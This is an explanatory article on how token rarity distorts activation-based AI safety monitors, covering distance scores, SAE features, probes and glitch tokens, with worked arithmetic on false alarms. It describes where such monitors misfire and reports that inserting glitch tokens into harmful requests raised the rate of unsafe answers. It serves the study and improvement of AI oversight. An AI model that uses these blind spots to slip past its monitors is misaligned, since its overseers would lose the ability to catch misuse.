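# How token rarity distorts what safety monitors built on a model's internals flag

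## Monitors that read a model's internals, and two meanings of "base rate"

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it produces any output. Some safety monitors read those numbers instead of the text. They flag a case when the numbers look unlike those from ordinary use, or when they contain a pattern that tends to accompany misuse. A person or a second model can then review the case. This monitoring takes little extra compute, because the model has already computed the numbers. One weakness is that an input can look unusual inside the model merely because its words are uncommon.

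Suppose a hospital pharmacist pastes forty prescriptions into a chat assistant and asks it to alphabetize them. The request is harmless, but if the monitor's developers used everyday chat as their sample of normal use, drug names like levothyroxine and apixaban hardly occur in it. The message may then get a high anomaly score, a number that rises as the model's internal state departs from normal. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) build monitors of this type in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, and they acknowledge that harmless inputs that are scarce in the training data "may receive high anomaly scores regardless of their safety".

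### From text to score

A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding, the most widespread way of building a token vocabulary. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. A common word like "the" soon becomes one token, while "levothyroxine" probably stays in several pieces, each of which may be more common than the whole word. A rare word can therefore be a rare sequence of common tokens.

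The model gives each token a list of numbers and revises that list at every layer. The numbers at a given layer and position are called the activation. In some of the models that Chen and colleagues studied, an activation has 4,096 numbers. Mallagundla and Patel (2026) explain in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* that the activation at any position depends on that token and everything before it, so the activation at "apixaban" also carries traces of the list where the name appears.

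A monitor is a system that scores a model's inputs, internals or outputs and flags some for review. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) sets out the remaining steps for monitors that informed Google's own deployment. These monitors take the activations from one layer near the middle of the model, one activation per token. A small classifier turns them into a single score for the whole prompt. The simplest version scores each token and averages the results. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes classifiers that instead keep a separate score for each token as the model writes, so an alert can come in the middle of an answer. Chen and colleagues' monitor reads only the last token of the model's reply, so the forty drug names can affect the score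 only through whatever the model has carried forward from them.

### Four kinds of monitor

Distance-based monitors need no examples of harm. Their developers choose a reference set of text they treat as normal, run it through the model and record the activations. A new input scores higher the further its activation lies from those of the reference set. The usual measure is Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for activations varying more in some directions than in others.

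Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models they had trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". The reference set held easy Alice questions. The test set held hard Alice and Bob questions, and the detector had to give the Bob questions higher scores. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means negative cases tend to score higher than positive ones. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B.

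In this experiment's original data, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every faulty one used Bob, so a detector could do well by reacting to a name missing from the reference set. Johnston and colleagues therefore spread the two roles over 32 names and kept the test names out of the reference set. On every task except modular addition, detection stayed the same or got worse, in many cases much worse. They take this as support for their suspicion that the detectors had been relying partly on the names. Bob is a very common English name, but its absence from the reference set was apparently enough for detectors to react to it.

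Other monitors first convert the activation into a more readable form. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training penalises the number of active features, so most are zero on any given token, and many respond to a single recognisable concept. For some of the models in Chen and colleagues' study, the dictionary has 16,384 features and an average input activates about 100. A monitor can watch chosen features or pass them to a small classifier. Mallagundla and Patel use SAE features to label the topic of each token in a reply, and Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports a classifier on SAE features that detects personal data for a company's AI agents.

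A dashboard ranks parts of a model and leaves the judgment to a person, such as someone investigating a suspicious transcript. It may rank them by how strongly they activated or by attribution, an estimate of how much a token or an internal component contributed to a particular output. A "flag" is then a place near the top of the list. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages on individual SAE features, shows the kind of material an investigator reads: a short label for the feature, the output words it promotes, and how often it is active.

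Finally, probes do learn from examples of what they should find. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on requests for help with cyberattacks and on harmless prompts, some deliberately similar to attacks. They also measured "overtriggering", their word for flagging harmless material such as ordinary user traffic.

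Labelled examples help a great deal when the harm at test time resembles the harm in training. On LLaMA3-8B, Chen and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.972 for a simple probe and 0.913 for Mahalanobis distance. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, and the gap was much wider when they set the false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags) to 5%. The probe then caught about 90% of the unsafe cases and the distance score about 41%.

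The argument for distance scores is that they can catch harms nobody has labelled yet. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data and then tested for them. A safety classifier alone caught 39% of these failures on average, and adding two anomaly detectors, one of them based on Mahalanobis distance, raised this to 45%. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that "not all anomalous situations are unsafe", and their benchmark includes 500 harmless conversations in machine-translated Swahili to measure the resulting false alarms.

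### Rare words are common as a group

Word frequencies are extremely unequal. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" alone makes up nearly 7% of the text and "of" about half as much, while about half of the 50,000 distinct words occur only once. According to Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common.

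Zipf's law is only an approximation. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three exact versions of the law on more than 30,000 books, and one of them fitted over 40% of the books across the whole range of frequencies. Token frequencies follow a pattern much like that of word frequencies, and Berman and Stapleton found that they come closer to Zipf's law as byte-pair encoding makes more merges.

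Some arithmetic shows what this means for a monitor. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 words that follows the law exactly. The word at rank 25,000 then turns up about once in 285,000 words of text. Yet the rarer half of the vocabulary together makes up about 6% of the text, so an average message of 200 words contains about a dozen such words. Measured figures fit the same picture. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found that the 2,500 commonest words cover 74.4% of one large training corpus and 75.5% of another, which leaves about a quarter of all running text to everything else. (The idealised vocabulary gives 74% for the same cut.)

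A monitor that reacted to any single rare word would therefore flag nearly every message of normal length. The pharmacist's message stands out for its high concentration of rare words. A reference set adds another problem because its word frequencies are also uneven. In a set the size of the Brown Corpus, half the distinct words would appear only once, and most drug names would not appear at all.

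### Two base rates

A base rate is how common something is overall, ignoring evidence about any particular case. Discussions of monitoring use the term for two different quantities.

One meaning of "base rate" is how often a token or feature occurs. For features, this is usually measured as density, the share of tokens on which the feature is active. In an SAE with 16,384 features, about 100 of which are active on each token, the average density is about 0.6%. Neuronpedia lists a feature for "terms related to monitoring activities and processes" with a density of 0.041%, or about one token in 2,400. Anyone with the model, the SAE and a body of text can measure density.

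The other base rate is how often the model misbehaves, or how often its users try to misuse it. Measuring this rate requires deciding, case by case, what counts as misbehaviour, and the rate may change with every new model or group of users.

Both numbers are usually small, but that doesn't mean the model is misbehaving when a rare feature fires. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of how often the feature fires when the model misbehaves to how often it fires when the model does not. If misbehaviour is rare, the feature's density is a fair estimate of the denominator, but it gives no information about the numerator. A low density leaves room for a high ratio, which is a legitimate reason to take an interest in rare features, but the feature may be just as rare during misbehaviour.

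The two rates also tend to have different units, since density is measured per token and misbehaviour more naturally per conversation. If a feature with a density of 0.041% fired independently at each token, a conversation of 2,000 tokens would have a 56% chance of containing it at least once. Real features cluster in particular texts, so the true figure is probably lower, but a feature that is rare per token can still be fairly common per conversation.

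Correcting for one base rate does not correct for the other. A monitor completely unaffected by token frequency could still produce mostly false alarms, because misbehaviour is so rare.

### Rare, improbable, important, harmful

Behind a flag there may be any of four properties, and they come apart easily.

A token or feature can be rare in the reference set, and this rarity depends on which text was chosen for the set, as the Alice and Bob prompts illustrate. Chen and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind. They added two sorts of harmless text that their reference set lacked, everyday sentence-completion problems and ordinary requests for help, to the harmless test cases. On Qwen3-8B, the AUROC of one of their detectors fell from 0.915 with familiar harmless text to 0.386 with the new material, which is worse than guessing. Across six models, the false positive rate on harmless text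 ranged from 12% to 92% until they recalibrated the scores. Neither of the new sources is known for unusual vocabulary, so the likely cause is an unfamiliar kind of text more than rare words. The experiment shows that absence from the reference set can make a detector much less accurate, but it doesn't show how much effect token frequency would have by itself.

A token can also be improbable in context, meaning that the model gives it a low probability based on the preceding words. Rare tokens are, on average, more improbable in context. In one of Kim's models, the average losses correspond to a typical predicted probability of about 1 in 42 for the 2,500 most common words and about 1 in 130,000 for the rarest 20,000. But the rare word "apixaban" is easy to predict after nine prescriptions for it, and the common word "banana" is very improbable in the middle of a lease.

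Whether a token matters to the output is a separate question. The pharmacist's alphabetical list depends on every drug name, whereas a surname in an email signature may make no difference to the reply. A strongly active feature can also have no effect on the output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a realistic configuration in which 77% of the features that matched a concept by correlation may have been noise, and it recommends using SAE signals only to route cases to closer review.

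A safety monitor is meant to detect harm, and text can be harmful without being rare, hard to predict or decisive for the answer. For example, someone can ask how to follow a person home unnoticed using only the few thousand most common words. Text can also have all three properties without endangering anybody, as a list of forty prescriptions can.

A high score alone doesn't show how much of a flag is due to rarity. Measuring that requires a frequency-matched control, meaning harmless text whose tokens or features are as rare as those in the flagged text. If the control scores just as high, the flag is no evidence of harm beyond the rarity itself. The experiments with new names and new kinds of harmless text come close to this comparison, but neither varied token frequency while holding the rest of the text fixed.

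## What rarity does to a token's representation inside the model

A monitor can react to rarity only if rare tokens produce different activations from common ones. The difference should be largest for under-trained tokens, which are in the vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in the training data. Researchers call the ones that cause very odd behaviour glitch tokens.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

The most famous glitch token is "SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found it in January 2023 while grouping similar tokens from the vocabulary shared by GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open language models. The same few strings kept turning up near the centre of clusters, whatever the cluster was about. They reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) that these strings made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models fail in a previously undocumented way.

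The behaviour was strangest in a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Asked to repeat "GoldMagikarp", it answered, "You said 'slaught'." They estimated that about 15% of its many thousands of answers contained "newcom", the beginning of "newcomer". Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), counts 374 anomalous tokens, 133 of which they considered "truly weird".

In a simpler test, they prompted each model with three examples of a string and its exact copy, followed by a fourth string to copy. GPT-J copied only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but all 100 random English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. GPT-2 XL copied 43 of the 85 anomalous tokens.

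GPT-J had almost certainly never seen the nonsense strings either. But the tokenizer splits such strings into short pieces that are common elsewhere, and training has adjusted the vectors for those pieces many times. SolidGoldMagikarp, by contrast, is a single token, and training has hardly adjusted its vector. The tokenizer probably splits drug names too, so the pharmacist's list can be rare text without containing any glitch tokens.

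### How an untrained token gets into the vocabulary

Commenters on the original post traced several of the names to a leaderboard of the most active members of r/counting, a Reddit community. A commenter on the Alignment Forum found a file that lists SolidGoldMagikarp and other usernames that have similar effects.

Such names become tokens because developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, on a smaller sample of text. Byte-pair encoding merges character sequences that are frequent in that sample, so a username that a few files repeat thousands of times can become a single token. If the developers then train the model on different text that lacks those files, the token stays in the vocabulary but never appears in training. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that many of 141 known glitch tokens never occur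 in a 9-billion-token public imitation of GPT-2's training data.

Tokens can also become rare in other ways. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, could trace some of these in detail for StarCoder2, a code model, because its developers published the text used to build its tokenizer. A single document illustrating how long a Java variable name can be had produced several long tokens of Lorem ipsum text without spaces. Byte-pair encoding also creates intermediate tokens that are rarely used. To build the username "TheNitromeFan", it must first build "TheNitrome", which the tokenizer almost never uses once the longer token exists. Many vocabularies also include placeholders that developers reserve for later use.

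### What the training loss does to the vectors

A language model uses an input vector and an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The input vector is what the model starts from when it reads the token. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of each output vector with the last layer's activation, and a larger product makes that token more probable. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, which is called tied embeddings.

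Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The gradient of this loss with respect to a token's output vector is (*p* − *y*)*h*, where *h* is the last activation, *p* is the token's predicted probability, and *y* is 1 if the token was the correct one and 0 otherwise. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of this gradient, so the correct token's output vector moves towards *h*, and every other token's output vector moves away from *h* in proportion to the probability the model assigned to that token.

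A token that never occurs in training is never the correct one, so updates only move its output vector away from the average activation. All such tokens receive nearly the same updates. Land and Bartolo therefore expected their vectors to end up pointing in a similar direction, which lets the model give all these tokens very low probabilities at once.

Input vectors behave differently, because the loss has no gradient for the input vector of a token that is absent from the text. Only weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every step, can change that vector. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, which are ordinary values, each step removes 0.003% of the vector's length, and about 5% of the length remains after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the vector keeps its random starting value.

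Tokens that are rare but do occur go through a milder version of this. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) show that the expected total gradient signal to a token's input vector is at most proportional to the token's frequency. In their example of a 200-billion-token training run, a token with a frequency of one in 120 million occurs about 1,660 times, while a token with a frequency of one in 120 occurs about 1.7 billion times. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that models learn rare tokens substantially later in training than frequent ones.

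Weight decay widens the gap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Pinto and colleagues in which weight decay disproportionately degraded low-frequency tokens, with no sign of this in the average training loss. It also cites Niu and colleagues, who found that the attention heads that copy earlier text work less well on rare tokens, although the task is the same. Rare tokens may therefore differ from common ones both in their starting vectors and in how the model processes them.

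### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned this reasoning into a detection method that needs the model's weights but none of its training data. If the input and output tables are separate, they rank tokens by the length of the input vector and treat the shortest as the most suspicious. If the tables are tied, they average the output vectors of some tokens they know to be untrained, such as placeholders. They then compute the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between this average and every other token's vector, and treat tokens at a small distance as suspicious.

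Neither ranking has a natural cut-off, so they took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and tested each one with repetitive prompts that would make any normal token a very likely next output. A token counts as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
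| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The first four rows are close to a natural experiment. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same collection as its tokenizer and has only 10. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has 178. More than four-fifths of the tokens tested in Qwen failed, so there are probably more beyond the 2% cut-off.

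OLMo's developers also supplied counts of how often each token occurs in its training data, and all of the indicators correlated strongly with these counts across ten orders of magnitude. When Land and Bartolo ran the repetition test on every testable token in OLMo's vocabulary, 191 failed, and more than 90% of those were in the top 2%.

The correlation between token frequency and the weights across the whole range matters more for monitoring than the glitch tokens. Under-trained tokens almost never occur in ordinary messages, so they can't cause many of a monitor's false alarms unless somebody inserts them on purpose. But the weights also reflect frequency for tokens that work well and do occur in ordinary messages.

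### Glitch tokens in newer models

Recent models still have glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested the full vocabularies of ten open models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7, and found that between 11.86% and 19.50% of each vocabulary failed.

These percentages are not comparable with the ones in the table, because Tang and colleagues counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed even once when asked to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. In some models, more than a quarter of the glitch tokens qualified only because the model miscounted their characters, which is little evidence that it never saw them. The percentages measure the share of tokens a model handles imperfectly, a much larger group than the under-trained ones.

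Their repair supports the undertrained-vector explanation. It leaves the model unchanged and replaces the glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same string. On average this fixed 85% of the failures. For example, one model took "fortawesome", the name associated with an icon library, for a game about building forts until the token was replaced. With glitch tokens inserted into 1,000 harmful requests per model, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them, and the repair reduced this to 6.1%.

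A monitor that reads a model's intermediate layers may well notice a glitch token. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), the developers of the GlitchProber detector found that such tokens considerably change both attention patterns and activity in these layers. Harmful vocabulary does not necessarily have this effect. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds clusters of ethically concerning tokens in the output table of Qwen2.5-1.5B, in a pattern that suggests they were over-represented in training.

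### Neurons and directions for ordinary rare tokens

For rare tokens that the model did learn, the most specific evidence comes from experiments on single neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes in its feed-forward block, the part that processes each position separately. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) replaced the activation of each last-layer neuron, one at a time, with its average value. They measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed, in either direction, in a sample of 25,088 tokens of web text. They counted a token as rare if it was below the 50th percentile of frequency, and kept only correctly spelled English words.

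The neurons fell into three groups when ranked by influence. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the top 1.7% formed a plateau of exceptionally high influence. Across roughly the next 11%, influence declined as a power of rank. It fell much faster across the remaining 87.4%, which had little effect.

*Distributed Specialization* (2025), by the same three researchers, repeated this on several sizes of Pythia and GPT-2 with a stricter definition of rarity, the 15th percentile. The plateau appeared again, with around 1% of the neurons, but not when they ran the analysis on common tokens. They had to leave out the very rarest tokens because these behaved inconsistently across analyses.

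The missing plateau for common tokens is better evidence than the size of the effect on rare ones, because almost any neuron will seem more influential on tokens that the model finds hard. If a model already gives the right token a probability near 1, small changes to the activation hardly affect the loss. It is less clear how the plateau neurons are organised. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) concludes that they are scattered and do not form separate modules. But in *Distributed Specialization*, plateau neurons scored higher than random neurons on a measure of clustering in all five models, although the difference was statistically significant in only one.

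These results are only indirectly relevant to monitors. The neurons influence the *prediction* of rare tokens, but they don't necessarily activate strongly when the model processes one as *input*. They are also in the last layer, while many monitors use activations from a layer near the middle. *Distributed Specialization* found hardly any difference between rare and common tokens in the attention layers just before the last feed-forward block.

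Frequency also seems to correspond to a direction in the space of token vectors. A linear regression can predict the logarithm of a token's frequency from its vector. In informal experiments on about twenty open models, the correlation between predicted and actual values was typically around 0.9 for both input and output tables. Moving GPT-2's last activation along this direction shifted the model's output towards rarer or more common words, but only when the move was very large. A direction can carry information about frequency without having much effect on what the model writes. A monitor might still respond to it, since distances and probes are sensitive to whatever varies in the activations.

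Before most computations, a model rescales its vectors to about the same length. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), rare tokens' vectors had higher variance before this step, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between count and variance. Information about the counts was still recoverable after the rescaling evened out the lengths.

### The largest activations belong to common tokens

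The most extreme known activation values in models are associated more with common tokens than with rare ones, which suggests that rarity doesn't simply make activations bigger.

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for dimensions of the last layer whose values are extreme for most inputs. They counted a value as extreme if it was in the top 1% of absolute values pooled across all dimensions and 50,000 passages, and called a dimension an outlier if its median value was extreme. Each of eight models had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand.

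They then set these outlier dimensions to zero. In Pythia-12B, which has 36 of them, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, while the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116. When all dimensions except those 36 were set to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and was still right 4.7% of the time. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions made practically no difference. The outlier dimensions evidently push the model towards very common words, and the other dimensions have to outweigh them for the model to predict a rarer word. OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and StableLM-12B departed from this pattern in various ways.

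"Massive activations" are a handful of values, about 1,000 times the average, that appear mainly in the middle layers and only at particular positions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that in nearly every model it examined, the first position of the text produces them whatever token is there. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention has the same effect on it in every prompt, turning its activation towards a direction that a feed-forward block then amplifies enormously. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves, so much the same happens to them.

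*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations arise abruptly in one layer and keep a stable direction from then on. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that all high-norm tokens within a model point in nearly the same direction (a vector's norm is its length). Researchers are still debating exactly what triggers massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a new mechanism and argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models.

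There is more agreement about which tokens are involved. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found that the positions that attract the most attention, which often coincide with massive activations, are the first token, punctuation, line breaks and function words such as "the", "is", "of" and "in". A monitor that ranked positions by the raw length of the activation would therefore put the first token and the full stops at the top, above the pharmacist's "apixaban".

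### Is rarer further out?

Whether rare tokens lie farther from the center of a model's vector space than common ones depends on what one measures, and published results differ even on the length of the vectors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that many of the longest output vectors in GPT-2 belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens. Jaiswal and colleagues found the opposite for input vectors in a LLaMA-type model with a billion parameters. The rarest tokens had the shortest vectors, which kept shrinking during training while those of common tokens grew.

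*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) finds that in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the logarithm of a token's frequency correlates at about −0.5 with the token's distance from a centroid, which is its own average position over a series of training snapshots. This means that the vectors of rare tokens moved around more during training. It doesn't show where they lie relative to other tokens, so the result is not the direct support for the picture that it appears to be.

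Rumbelow and Watkins measured how far tokens lie from the centre of the whole vocabulary. In GPT-J the average distance is 1.00, but the glitch token SolidGoldMagikarp is only 0.06 away. In the smallest GPT-2 the glitch tokens are also the closest to the centre, at about 1.5 against an average of 3.4. In GPT-2 XL, however, they are among the furthest, at about 3.3 against an average of 1.8, and the closest tokens are words like "It", "That" and "been".

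In GPT-J, which has separate input and output tables, the strangest tokens can sit near the centre of the input vectors because they are untrained. Trained vectors point in many directions, so their average is close to zero even though hardly any of them is. An untrained vector is also close to zero if it started out small or weight decay has shrunk it, and it has none of the content that moves other vectors away from the centre. A score based on distance from this centre would therefore rate SolidGoldMagikarp as one of the most normal tokens in the vocabulary. The reversal in GPT-2 XL has no agreed explanation, though Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the models may have started from different random values.

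The plain average of a vocabulary's word vectors is also the wrong centre for most monitors. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Zipfian Whitening* that this average counts every word once, although "the" is about a million times as frequent in actual text as "isotropy". Their random sample of the vocabulary included "scintillation", "rubato" and "skookum", while their sample of running text included "the", "for" and "four". Finding the centre of text requires weighting each word's vector by its frequency.

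The two centres can be far enough apart to change which words look typical. Suppose the 2,500 most common words of a 50,000-word vocabulary all sit at position 0 on a line and the other 47,500 sit at position 10. The plain average is 9.5. If the common words make up 74% of the text, as in the idealised vocabulary described earlier, the average over text is 2.6. Rare words are then closer to the plain average (0.5 away, compared with 9.5 for common words), but common words are closer to the average over text (2.6 away, compared with 7.4 for rare words).

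Yokoi and colleagues show that the choice of average also matters for real vectors, which don't divide neatly into two groups. They used each kind of average to recentre and rescale GloVe, an older set of word vectors, then compared the similarities between vectors with people's similarity judgments. The agreement score was 66.9 with frequency weighting and 52.2 without.

A distance-based monitor normally takes its average over activations from running text. This weights each token by its frequency, so common tokens largely determine where the center is. The evidence that rare tokens lie far from the center is strongest for this kind of average, at least in the lower layers of older models such as BERT, where *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) found this pattern. So SolidGoldMagikarp's place in the middle of GPT-J's vocabulary is no reason to expect such a monitor to give rare tokens low scores.

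A token's activation changes with its context. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites two findings about BERT. The more frequent a word is, the shorter its vectors tend to be, but the vectors from its occurrences also fill a larger sphere. A common word in an unusual sentence could therefore lie further out than a rare word in a typical one.

Context can also make different words nearly indistinguishable. Jaiswal and colleagues compared activations from sentences that were identical except for one token, using pairs of similar words such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen". The two activations stayed very close through most of the layers and separated only towards the end. If this also holds for drug names that differ greatly in frequency, replacing "apixaban" with "aspirin" throughout the pharmacist's list might hardly change the score of a monitor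 in the middle of the model. The monitor would then be reacting more to the presence of a list of drugs than to the rarity of any one name.

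## Anomaly scores based on distance from normal activations

To score activations by Mahalanobis distance, developers first compute the mean of the reference set's activations at one layer, *μ*, and their covariance matrix, *Σ*, which records how much each number varies and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. A new activation *y* gets the score

*d* = √[(*y* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*y* − *μ*)]

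If an activation were a single number, *d* would be its distance from the mean in standard deviations. An activation has thousands of numbers, so the formula scales the distance in each direction by how much the reference activations vary in that direction. A deviation of a given size therefore counts for more where they vary little. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) bases a monitor on this property. The monitor scores how the activation changes from one layer to the next, and the paper reports that the clearest signs of misbehaviour lie in dimensions that hardly vary on clean inputs. But the formula gives the same extra weight to a rare token that moves the activation in such a dimension.

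Chen and colleagues' monitor scores only the last token of a reply. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead computes a distance for every token of an answer and averages the distances to detect false answers. With that method, each drug name in the pharmacist's alphabetized list would add to the score directly.

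### Distance as improbability

A multivariate Gaussian is the bell curve extended to many dimensions. If developers fit one to the reference activations, the negative logarithm of its density at *y* is

−log *p*(*y*) = ½*d*² + ½ log|*Σ*| + (*D*/2) log 2π

where *D* is the number of numbers in an activation. The last two terms are the same for every activation, so ranking activations by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the fitted Gaussian.

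A high score therefore means that, according to the fitted curve, few reference activations lie near the one being scored. The score partly measures rarity, and developers who use it for safety are assuming that harmful cases are rare in the same sense.

### A typical rare token can outscore an odd common one

Suppose an activation were a single number. Common tokens make up 95% of the reference set, and their values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rare tokens make up the other 5%, with values on a bell curve with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. The pooled mean is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The pooled variance is the variance within each group plus the variance between them, 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 4² = 1.76, so the pooled standard deviation is about 1.33.

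| Token | Value | Distance from its own group's mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical common token | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Odd common token | 3 | 3 | 2.11 |
| Odd common token on the other side | −3 | 3 | 2.41 |
| Typical rare token | 4 | 0 | 2.86 |

Only about 1 in 740 common tokens has a value of 3 or more, while the rare token at 4 is exactly average for rare tokens. The rare token still gets the highest score. If the monitor flagged every score above 2.5, it would flag about 3.5% of all tokens, and 97% of those would be rare.

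Dividing by the standard deviation can't correct this, because it scales every distance equally. Adding rare tokens to the reference set moves the mean towards them, but the token at 3 would outscore the one at 4 only if rare tokens made up more than seven-eighths of the set.

Part of the error comes from fitting one bell curve to two groups. The true density of this mixture is about 0.020 at 4, 0.016 at 3 and 0.004 at −3, so a monitor that used the true density would rank both odd common tokens as more anomalous than the typical rare one. But if rare tokens make up only 0.5% of the reference set, the density at 4 falls to about 0.002, below the densities at 3 and −3, and even a perfect density estimate ranks the typical rare token as the most anomalous of the three. A better-fitting curve helps when the error comes from poor fit, but not when it comes from rarity itself. This is why some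 corrections score each group separately or subtract a second distance that measures what *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) calls "generic rarity".

Real activations have thousands of dimensions. For Gaussian data in *D* dimensions, the squared distance averages *D* and has a standard deviation of √(2*D*). With 4,096 dimensions, the average is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 91. The corresponding distance is about 64, within the typical range of 50 to 100 that Feng and colleagues report for their detectors. The typical rare token in the example has a squared distance of 8.2, which would be too small to stand out from the ordinary variation in the other dimensions.

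Moving the rare group further out would have only a limited effect on its distance score, because doing so also increases the pooled variance. If both groups are equally scattered, the squared distance of the rare group's centre cannot exceed (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the group's share of the reference set. The limit is 19 for a share of 5% and 9,999 for a share of one in 10,000. There is no limit for a kind of token that is missing from the reference set.

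By this arithmetic, rare tokens that form one large group should have little effect on a high-dimensional score, unless their activations are also more scattered than those of common tokens. Rare tokens could have a large effect if each one is very rare and shifts the activation in its own direction. Whether real rare tokens behave like this has to be measured.

### The first direct measurement

Li, Zhu and colleagues measured the link between token frequency and distance in *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), and knew of no earlier report of it. They had set out to study which layers of a model respond to a word that doesn't fit its sentence. A model computes word probabilities only at its last layer, so they fitted a Gaussian to the activations at each layer and scored every token by its negative log-likelihood under that Gaussian. By the equation above, this score ranks tokens in the same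 order as Mahalanobis distance.

They used the smaller "base" versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three models from around 2019. Each has 12 layers on top of its initial token vectors, and each activation has 768 numbers. They fitted the Gaussians on 1,000 random sentences (about 15,000 tokens) from the British National Corpus, a broad collection of British English. Fitting on more sentences barely helped. They then scored the tokens in 5,000 other sentences from the corpus and correlated the tokens' scores with the logarithm of their frequency.

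In the lower layers of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, anomaly scores correlated strongly with token rarity, with rarer tokens scoring higher. The correlation gradually weakened towards the upper layers. A small correlation remained in the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, but in XLNet it eventually disappeared.

Li and colleagues explain the link in much the same way as in the two-group example. Rare tokens occupy a different region from common ones, and the Gaussian mainly fits the common ones' region. As evidence, they plotted RoBERTa's activations along the directions of greatest variation and marked the rarest 20% of tokens. In all four layers they plotted, from layer 1 to layer 10, the rare tokens occupied a separate region.

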